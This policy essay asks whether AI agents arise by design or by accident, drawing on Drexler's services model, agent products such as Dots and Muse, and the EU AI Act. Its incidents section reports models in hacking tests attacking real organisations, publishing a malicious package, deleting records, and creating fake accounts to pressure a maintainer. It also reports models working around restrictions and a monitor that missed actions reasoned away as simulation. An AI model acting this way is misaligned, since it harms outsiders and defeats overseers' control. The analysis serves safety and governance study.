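Drexler's supporters can describe a subagent as a nearly perfect example of a service, because it stops after reporting back. The orchestrator resembles a project manager, and dividing the work into separate jobs leaves a record that a single long attempt would not. In Claude Code, a subagent normally gets the tools and permissions of the conversation that started it, except for a few. Thirty subagents can therefore do more work at once than one model could, without gaining access to anything the first model couldn't open.

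Critics can describe the same arrangement as a system that sets its own size. The orchestrator determines how many instances to start, what information each one gets and when to send them back to work. No subagent needs information about the purpose of the whole system. If the bicycle firm's invoice service had one subagent draft emails to suppliers and another pay bills under 500 euros, each would be doing something harmless, and neither could detect that large orders were being split to avoid the clerk.

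Subagents also tend to lack the variety that Drexler's argument about collusion relies on. A subagent that a user defines in Claude Code runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it, and Moonshot trained K2.5 with earlier versions of K2.5 as its subagents.

Which of the two descriptions fits depends a good deal on whether delegation gives a system new access. With default settings, delegation mostly adds speed, and limits a person sets on the first model also apply to the models it starts. But a subagent's definition can include connections to outside services that the main conversation lacks, and Anthropic suggests asking Claude to write that definition. Claude Code detects a new definition within seconds and can use it for the next task. Ordinarily a person still has to ask for the file, and Anthropic advises the user to open it and confirm that it matches the request.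 Like any approval step, this review protects the user only if she reads what Claude has written.

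## How memory, schedules and connected accounts turn assistants into agents

An assistant can also become an agent without extra training or subagents, when people connect it to other software. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether 48 euros a month is a lot for broadband. The chatbot compares a few plans, says yes, and stops. With a memory, a timer and access to his accounts, the same model could manage his household bills for years.

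### What each addition does

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so memory features save notes and add the relevant ones to later prompts. Many notes are plain facts, such as the man's postcode, and only save him some typing. But if a note says he is trying to spend less on bills, the model may treat it much like an instruction. When he asks for help with moving house, the assistant may bring up the broadband contract. If the software writes its own notes, he may never have given such an instruction. The aim could come from a summary he hasn't read, based on three or four conversations.

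A timer lets the system act when nobody has asked it to. An ordinary program sends the model a prompt at seven every morning, or whenever an email arrives. After ChatGPT came out, some people who doubted that tools turn into agents pointed out that language models react to a prompt and then stop. This is still true, but the prompt no longer has to come from a person.

The timer also lets the assistant run more often than a person would start it, which removes a limit that few people think of as a safeguard. Suppose one run in 1,000 ends in an unwanted action. Somebody who starts the assistant five times a week can expect one such action about every four years. A timer that starts it every hour would run it 8,760 times a year, which would lead to almost nine unwanted actions.

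Connected accounts let the assistant affect the world. Without them it can only draft a complaint to the broadband company, but if it has access to the man's email account, it can send the complaint from his address, and the company will assume he wrote it.

Each new account also gives the assistant information that can affect what it does in all the others. With n accounts, there are n(n − 1) routes from information in one to an action in another, so two accounts have two routes and ten have 90. The man approved ten connections one at a time, and he probably thought about what the assistant would do in each account. He is much less likely to have considered that a sentence in a supplier's email could lead to a payment from his bank.

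A common interface for tools reduces the work of connecting assistants to apps. If programmers have to write separate code for every pairing of an assistant with an app, ten assistants and 4,000 apps require 10 × 4,000 = 40,000 pieces of code. If everyone follows one standard, each assistant and each app needs only one piece, or 4,010 in total. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and other large AI companies have adopted it. Google's A2A standard does something similar for messages between agents from different developers. These standards add no goals, but they can let people connect an app with a click instead of a programming project, so people think less about whether to do it.

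Timers and connections are much older than language models, and on their own they don't add much agency. A programmer commenting on Language Log's *What makes an AI system an agent?* describes an old stock control system that ordered goods when a shop's supply fell below a level set by the manager, and asks whether it was an AI agent. The system acted unprompted and spent money, but like Miehling and colleagues' thermostat, it had no model of what its actions did and could not change its approach.

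Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the post, replied that such systems have existed for about as long as computers. In the early 1980s, a group he belonged to at Bell Labs tried to have networked programs schedule its meetings. The group gave up, partly because other people could veto any proposed time. A language model can handle more of this work because it can read a refusal and write a reply.

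### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

Hobbyists were connecting language models to other software by the summer of 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out. The best-known early attempt was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023. It ran GPT-4, a model OpenAI had already trained, in a loop. The user typed a goal, and the program had the model break the goal into tasks, work on them using web searches and files, and save the results for later.

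Auto-GPT attracted enormous attention but often got stuck repeating the same steps. Some observers took this as evidence that language models had little agency. Others thought one quick public attempt was weak evidence and expected more serious ones. Those attempts did follow, and their success came at least as much from better models as from better loops.

OpenClaw, an assistant that became popular in early 2026, also began as the "weekend project" of one programmer, Peter Steinberger, who released it in November 2025 (Binns, 2026). It runs on the user's own computer and takes messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. Fortune (2026) calls it "always on" because it can manage email and control a web browser without waiting for a prompt.

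The project began as Warelay and had five names in under ten weeks. It inspired Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Willison (2026) called it an open-source version of the "digital personal assistant pattern", which suggests the idea was already familiar. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation.

### Dots and Muse

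OpenAI added the same parts to its products in stages. In January 2025, it released Operator, an agent that could fill in web forms and place orders, and let ChatGPT run tasks on a schedule. That July, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented a successor to Operator with its own computer. The new agent could also connect to a user's Gmail account, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. With ChatGPT Work, released in July 2026, a scheduled task could include operating a person's computer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

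OpenAI's Dots, launched on 29 September 2026, combine memory, schedules and connected accounts. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to over 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's launch page, quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). It remembers past conversations and decisions and learns its user's preferences. A user can give it a task, such as watching an internet bill, and it continues after the user closes the app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) calls such a task a "standing assignment".

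Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. This makes the web browser a common interface, because a dot can use many sites that nobody has written a connection for.

Dots were at first available only on expensive plans, including ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that the company had called Dots "compute-heavy" a month earlier and credits more efficient models for the change. Computing costs had kept always-on agents from most users, and that obstacle shrank within about two months. Forlini does not report how many people use Dots.

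Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. Once a user shares a goal, Muse helps make a plan and then, in Meta's words, "advances the work on its own" (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). It can fill out forms and negotiate for the user.

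More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some may have tried it once out of curiosity, so the figure is better evidence that people were interested in Muse than that they delegated work to it.

### Drexler's "no compelling value"

Drexler claimed in his 2019 report that AGI agents offer "no compelling value", because services could supply everything people want from them. Dots and Muse do not directly refute this, because they are not AGI agents in Drexler's sense. A dot gets most of its abilities from other software, and OpenAI has begun to send different tasks to different models to save computing power, which is how Drexler expected a pool of services to work. Neither company advertises an agent that redesigns itself.

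The products also fit his broader model, since in his later update Drexler counts task-focused agents among its components.

But Shah's definition also requires a service to finish its task in bounded time, and some of the advertised jobs have no end. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that helps to launch a small business and will "then keep looking for leads as your business grows". OpenAI calls such jobs "ongoing responsibilities". Another dot has a job that ends with a refund. It notices that a television has become $300 cheaper since the user bought it, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

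An ongoing responsibility can be divided into bounded tasks. A program that compares this month's internet bill with last month's, reports any increase and then stops is a service, even if it runs automatically every month for ten years. The user chose what that program watches, but OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask", so the system chooses some of its tasks itself.

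Rob Hoeijmakers, who runs a small business, at first had trouble seeing what was new about dots. His AI tools already had access to his documents, correspondence and calendar, and he could automate recurring tasks. After a few days with a dot, he concluded in *ChatGPT Dots* (2026) that it moves the user from starting conversations to handing over responsibilities. One user's first impression is thin evidence of value, but it shows that customers are paying for initiative, since they could already buy memory, timers and connections separately.

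OpenAI limits what dots can do on their own initiative. When a dot looks for ways to help without being asked, it can read connected apps but not change anything in them. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication and prepared the invoice, but sent it only after he approved. Dots must also ask before changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*.

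Separating the choice of a task from the power to act is a precaution in the spirit of Drexler's work. That separation depends on approval steps, but users can write their own rules about when a dot needs permission. A user who gets tired of approving invoices can probably waive that step, as Claude Code users did with approval for commands.

Dots and Muse are therefore more open-ended than the services Drexler described and far more limited than the agents he warned about. His forecast about AGI agents still stands, since nobody sells one. The argument behind it looks weaker, because companies expect people to value a system that persists and takes the initiative, even when bounded services could do each of its jobs. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's apps.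 He is forecasting revenue for his own company's product, and the forecast will take longer than three months to test.

### A prediction from 2020

A forum post from December 2020 came closer to describing these products. It argued that Drexler had left out software companies' incentive to personalise their services. The more closely a service fits one person's needs, the more it resembles an agent acting for that person. Services will therefore become more like agents if customers want personalisation and companies get better at processing the information this requires.

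The post described a hypothetical start-up whose wealthy, technically skilled early customers would pay a monthly fee for software that handled information and decisions for them, as an extension of themselves. The software would run in a private, encrypted account, and the company would work hard to earn customers' trust. Much of this has happened. Dots started on a $100 plan, and OpenAI describes a dot as "an extension of you". Muse gives each user a separate virtual machine, and Meta stresses privacy and safety in its marketing.

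The post was less accurate about who would sell such agents. It gave Facebook and Google as examples of companies that would struggle to win enough trust because their revenue comes from third parties. Facebook's owner, Meta, now has one of the most popular personal agents, Muse. Meta seems to have taken the trust problem seriously, since it promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. It plans to take a cut of transactions instead, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). This avoids the conflict of interest over advertising but creates a new one, because Meta will earn more from an agent that finds things to buy.

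The post also predicted that agents would develop gradually as companies personalised existing services. Dots and Muse do include personalisation, but their companies launched them as new products and called them agents from the first day. The post described its argument as speculative and gave no dates or numbers, so it deserves more credit for identifying the incentive than for forecasting how events would unfold.

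### Who set out to build an agent

OpenAI and Meta plainly wanted agents. In mid-2025, more than a year before OpenAI launched Dots, Isa Fulford of its agent team said that memory would be very important for agents, and that future ones should do things without the user having to ask. She said this in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Altman compared a dot at the launch to a "high agency engineer" to whom users could delegate ambitious work. The full title of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) includes the words "personal AI agent."

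Between January 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI's products gained a scheduler, a browser and connected accounts, and then began to act on their own initiative. Fulford's remarks show that OpenAI had this direction in mind at least from the middle of that period. A gradual change from assistant to agent can therefore be deliberate, even if it looks accidental to someone who sees only the successive products.

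Steinberger built OpenClaw as an agent on purpose, because he wanted an assistant that could do things for him, but its spread was closer to an accident. A weekend project does not go through the reviews that a company can require before a launch. Steinberger also did not have to decide whether thousands of strangers should connect OpenClaw to their email, since each of them made that decision separately.

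Ordinary offices probably come closest to building agents by accident. Decades later, the programmer with the stock control system was still unsure whether it had been an agent. Hoeijmakers had most of the parts of a dot in place before OpenAI offered him one, and had thought of them as ways to use AI in his work. In a larger office, as with the bicycle firm's invoice service, different people can add the parts without anyone keeping track of them all. Nobody knows how often this happens, because firms can't report agents they haven't recognised.

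Sellers can also make the decision for such firms. OpenAI has enabled Dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. A company that bought the plan for a chatbot and leaves the settings alone will give its staff access to personal agents, and employees can decide which accounts to connect.

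## What the incidents of 2026 show about intention

In 2026, several AI companies reported that their models had broken into real organisations' computers or sent false information to real websites. Most of the known cases happened during tests. The fuller reports describe both what people had set up and what the models did, so readers can work out which parts people intended.

### Break-ins during security tests

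Developers often test their models' hacking skills with an exercise called *capture the flag*. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four exercises in which Claude models attacked real systems.

One outside company, Irregular, built all four exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the exercises were connected to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, which is standard in such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

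Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it worked out that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

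In July, Anthropic thought the first three incidents were closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company took this as an explanation of their behaviour. By September, it thought it had relied too much on the models' own accounts. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record, with changes that made it clearer the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

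Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies the next action, and *recklessness* means continuing a task even when it could do harm. The models had these faults to different degrees. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns.

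Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly reasoned that something about the situation was fake. But the large difference between Mythos 5 and the newer models suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour through training.

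Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins by their models. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Internet access on purpose

A model also misbehaved when it had permission to use the internet, so the open connection was not the whole problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

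In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) concluded that this caused no real-world harm but was still serious.

AISI's researchers later repeated the exercise in simulation and also asked the model about it directly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. So the attacks can't all have come from failing to realise that people were real. The problem was particularly bad in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

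### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip saying it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who didn't learn of it until Anthropic told them in October.

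Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In other cases, Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that required a fee or an access token, or got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers all these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal effects.

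Its general explanation is "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. That describes most of the cases well, and agentic training tends to reward this habit. It fits the Philadelphia tip less well, because the instruction was to invent a task and perform it, and no restriction seems to have stood in the way. Haiku 4.5 did roughly what it was told, although a sensible person would have ignored the instruction on that page.

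### Chosen, mistaken and unchosen

For the cases with the fullest public accounts, the elements can be separated as follows:

| Case | What people chose | What went wrong in the set-up | What nobody chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four exercises | An agent, a hacking task, no cyber safeguards | A connection to the internet | Attacks on real organisations |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | An agent, a hacking task, no cyber safeguards, internet access | No fault in the connection, which was deliberate | Malicious code and fake accounts aimed at a real person |
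| Haiku 4.5 in Philadelphia | An agent that invents and performs tasks on random web pages | The random choice included a police form | A false tip |

The mistaken connection in the first row explains how the models could reach real organisations, but their training probably has more to do with why they attacked them. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated as intended, and that is very likely true. In the AISI case, however, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even though there was no such mistake.

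The four prompts in the first row were also incomplete. None stated which systems belonged to the exercise or limited where the model could look for the flag. A Korean summary of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the later cases by stating the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It adds that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so clearer test instructions can't be the only remedy.

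Developers' decisions contributed even to the actions in the last column. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained the second without these tasks and also penalised it for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on the company's tests of alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend), but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

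The company now says that removing those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. For a later comparison, it gave a partly trained Mythos 5 a wider set of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

The attack on PyPI was unintended in a weaker sense than the table suggests, because somebody at Anthropic chose the version of the model that had less practice at giving up, though nobody there chose the attack itself. Anthropic probably failed to foresee the attack. It knew of milder forms of both faults, but had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

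This bears on Drexler's condition that safety need not greatly impede development. Anthropic had weak evidence that the practice tasks made the model lazy, but it has since concluded that they were not particularly responsible. If so, the safer version would have served customers better than the company feared, which helps Drexler's case. But a developer with a large safety team still gave up a safety measure because the product seemed better without it. "Reckless" is too strong a word for that decision, though it may describe the model.

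### Intended agents, unintended actions

All of these models were agents before anything went wrong. Their developers had trained them to work through long tasks with tools, and the testers were using them as agents. The incidents are good evidence that an agent can do things its developers never wanted, but they don't support the critics' claim that agents emerge from services nobody meant to turn into agents.

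The incidents also don't show models developing lasting goals of their own. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. This is close to Drexler's picture of goal pursuit as a skill applied to a task. But it is only limited reassurance, because a single assigned exercise was enough to keep the models attacking outsiders for hours.

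A documented case of accidental emergence would need services that did separate, bounded jobs and together began to pursue something. Older automated systems provide some cases of unplanned behaviour, though very few that look like agency. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that a textbook about flies, *The Making of a Fly*, was on sale on Amazon for more than a million dollars. Two sellers were using software to set their prices. One kept its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other kept its price at 1.270589 times the first. Each round of adjustments multiplied the price by

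0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, the price of a $100 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds. The real book's price reached $23.7 million before somebody intervened. Neither seller planned this, but the two programs weren't pursuing a high price. They had no model of their prices' effects and would have followed the same rules even if every customer had disappeared.

Experiments on pricing come closer. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each learned to maximise its own profit, and they settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Returning to a target after a disturbance is what Soares means by "wanting" in the behavioural sense. There is also some evidence from real markets.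 Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in German towns with two or three competing petrol stations, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software, though the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted it.

These programs are at best a partial example. Each was already optimising profit over time, so the agency didn't arise entirely from the connection between them, and the petrol data don't show what the software's goal was. No well-documented case from 2026 is a better example. There is very little evidence of agents arising from ordinary AI services, and the argument that they do still depends mostly on hypothetical examples like the bicycle firm's invoice service.

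The thin record is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because investigators have been looking for something else. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own evaluations, training environments and subagents. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found no other incidents as severe as the four. But it would have missed a system that slowly became an agent using only the access people had given it, and nobody runs a comparable search through the software settings of finance departments.

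### Taking access away

The companies responded to the incidents partly by making their models less independent. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. The cutoff will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026). AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

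Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced tools meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that both companies have paused some training or slowed some releases, but neither is stopping.

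Anthropic took its evaluations offline within days of deciding to, which it could not have done if it had become unable to operate without autonomous agents. This is direct evidence for Drexler's view that people can choose how much autonomy to allow. But somebody has to notice a problem first. Anthropic didn't find the January break-in by the early Opus 4.6 until August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

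Automatic monitoring can shorten such delays, but it has some gaps. When Anthropic tested its safeguards on the first three break-ins, the new blocking system reliably caught the behaviour. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

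Autonomy is also easiest to remove in tests, because cutting off internet access makes an evaluation less realistic but doesn't deprive any customer of a service. Anthropic disconnected its evaluations from the internet on 9 October, less than two weeks before it announced the wider auto-mode default. The two decisions can be consistent, since the products have safeguards that the hacking exercises lacked, but the company still reduced its models' independence in testing while extending it in the products it sold.

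## Rules that forbid building agents

Anthropic could disconnect its evaluations from the internet, so a government could presumably order a company to do the same, or forbid it to build such an independent system. Such rules are the natural policy for people who think agents are a design choice. Proposals range from voluntary guidelines to outright prohibitions. The European Union's AI Act shows how a law based on purpose might work, because much of it depends on what a builder intends a system to do, although it does not forbid agents.

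### Drexler's guidelines

In 2019 Drexler suggested interim guidelines that would place little burden on researchers. He thought the AI research of the time was safe from catastrophic risks, partly because the systems were weak and partly because of how people built them. The guidelines could start as a record of what developers were already doing right. Developers tried out whole families of designs and tasks, and so learned what each kind of system could do and how it tended to surprise people. They built products for bounded tasks and tested them before release. They also assembled systems from distinct modules, which are easier to understand and replace than a single undifferentiated program.

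Drexler hoped that drafting these rules would bring AI developers and safety researchers together, so that they could write more demanding ones later. He admitted that the first version would not have to achieve much, because there was no danger in 2019.

He thought such guidelines could make AI safer "without seeking to impede the momentum of competitive AI development". A rule that matches what firms would do anyway needs little enforcement, and a rival gains nothing by breaking it. But a committee that wrote down normal practice in late 2026 would have to include agentic training, subagents and a default setting under which one model approves another's actions, along with careful testing such as Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. To limit firms to bounded services, the committee would have to ask them to give up something that customers pay for, and voluntary guidelines are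 poorly suited to that.

Drexler warned that an unconstrained pool of services could build AGI agents on request. His warning leaves open who would impose the constraints and how a service would recognise a forbidden request. A customer could order a planning program one day and a program to carry out its plans the next, without mentioning an agent in either order. Drexler's discussion of defences relies less on preventing construction than on surveillance that would cap the physical harm any untrustworthy party could do. He accepted that crude security measures might require strict limits on people's physical resources.

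### Proposals for a prohibition

Some researchers would forbid developers from building AI agents beyond a certain level of autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), ranks systems by how much the model controls the program around it.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
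|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
| Router | Which of two or more paths to take | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and how | What the program does overall |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues oppose building systems at the last level of autonomy, where they define a system as able to write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They argue that such complete freedom could let a system override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

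They reached this view by collecting statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, news articles and research, then sorting the benefits and risks by the value at stake, such as accuracy or safety. For each value, they considered what happens as the model controls more. If a model that picks one tool makes a mistake, the program uses the wrong tool. Over many steps, mistakes build on one another, and at the last level nothing limits their consequences. An agent that needs less guidance can also help its user more. This method gives good reasons to think that risk rises with autonomy, but it doesn't measure how much, so it can't show that the line belongs between the fourth and fifth levels rather than, say, between the third and fourth.

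The prohibition is also hard to apply. Codex routinely writes and runs code, so whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on whether its sandbox constrains it enough. A builder can be wrong about that, as Anthropic was about the isolation of its hacking exercises. The prohibition would also miss the bicycle firm's invoice service, which never needs to write code because it can split orders and pay bills with the functions people gave it.

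Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay last revised in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) would instead prohibit AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which is how he defines AGI. A system can have some of these properties without having all three. A self-driving car acts independently but only drives. A program that predicts protein shapes may outperform every chemist, but does only that job. A chatbot without tools has broad knowledge but only answers questions.

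According to the website for Aguirre's essay, Keep the Future Human, systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence must not be built until people can guarantee that they are secure. In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre proposes closing the "gates" to uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while people build many other forms of AI and the institutions to manage them. He calls the permitted kind "Tool AI", as Karnofsky did.

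Aguirre and Drexler want much the same products but differ over how to get them. Drexler hoped that companies would build services mainly because of their practical advantages, while Aguirre thinks that companies are already moving toward agents instead.

A rule against combining autonomy, generality and intelligence would be easier to accept than a rule against autonomy alone, because it would still allow most useful products. Its weakness is that autonomy is easier to add than the other two. General-purpose models already have a good deal of generality and intelligence, and a programmer can turn one into a capable coding agent with about 100 lines of code. A regulator would have to watch everyone who might add autonomy, or limit the models themselves.

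Both proposals describe what a system can do rather than what its builder wants. But both would forbid development, and before a system exists, regulators can judge only the builder's plans. To enforce either prohibition in time, they would need some way to establish what a company is trying to build.

### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system in Article 3 as one that can operate "with varying levels of autonomy", which covers both a translation service and an agent. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, says that agents are not a separate legal category and that the ordinary rules for AI systems and models apply to them, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, reports that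 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, took a similar view in April, while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

The act allows *high-risk* systems but places the heaviest duties on them. Some are safety components of regulated products. Others have a purpose on a fixed list that covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. The list includes ranking job applicants, for example, but not translating descriptions of vases.

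A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider, roughly the company that develops it, intends for it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the legal definition, under which the evidence for this intention is the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. Officials therefore don't have to work out what anyone at the company privately thought.

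The European Commission treats a system's purpose as the only test of whether it belongs on the list of high-risk uses, regardless of human involvement. Human involvement can matter later, if a provider seeks an exemption because its system does only a narrow or preparatory task, but adding an approval step isn't enough to earn the exemption. So removing an approval step doesn't make a system high-risk. A program that scores people for loans is on the list even if a bank clerk makes every final decision, while an agent that runs an online shop unattended usually would not be.

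Autonomy does matter elsewhere in the act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the level of autonomy. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reverse its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely on machines automatically. This last requirement addresses the problem Anthropic found with its testers, but awareness may not fix it, and the article applies only to high-risk systems.

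The act also has rules for general-purpose models, the kind on which most agents run. An annex lists criteria for deciding whether such a model poses *systemic risk*, including the computing power used in training, the number of business customers, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Providers of these models must manage the risks, including those from use in agents. These rules apply regardless of the builder's purpose.

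The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the act to delay them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. The Commission's guidelines are also still a draft. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the final version should be ready by the end of 2026. It will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The evidence on how well rules about purpose work is therefore mostly legal argument rather than experience.

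### Companies that say what they are building

A purpose-based rule would work best against a company that sets out to build an agent. If a law prohibited systems intended to pursue open-ended goals without human approval, and defined intention as the AI Act does, companies' public statements would be evidence of intent. OpenAI has promised that a dot will keep looking for leads as a business grows, Meta has described an agent that advances work on its own, and Moonshot has published the formula it used to reward a model for starting subagents.

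Companies now have a commercial reason to call a product an agent even when it does little by itself, as Microsoft does with a program that only goes as far as drafting a payment. If building agents were illegal, the same companies would have a reason to call their agents workflows or services. Drexler's supporters could supply some of the vocabulary, since Drexler describes "agentic" workflows as a way to organise bounded tasks.

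Something like this is already happening with the high-risk rules. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* reports that some providers of general-purpose systems have added licence terms that forbid high-risk uses. If a provider can avoid the duties by adding one sentence to a contract, the rule mainly changes how contracts are written.

The European Commission's draft guidelines close part of this gap. If a provider presents a product as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the product's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't help if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. This makes it harder to sell an agent under another name, because customers have to learn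 somehow that the product acts by itself.

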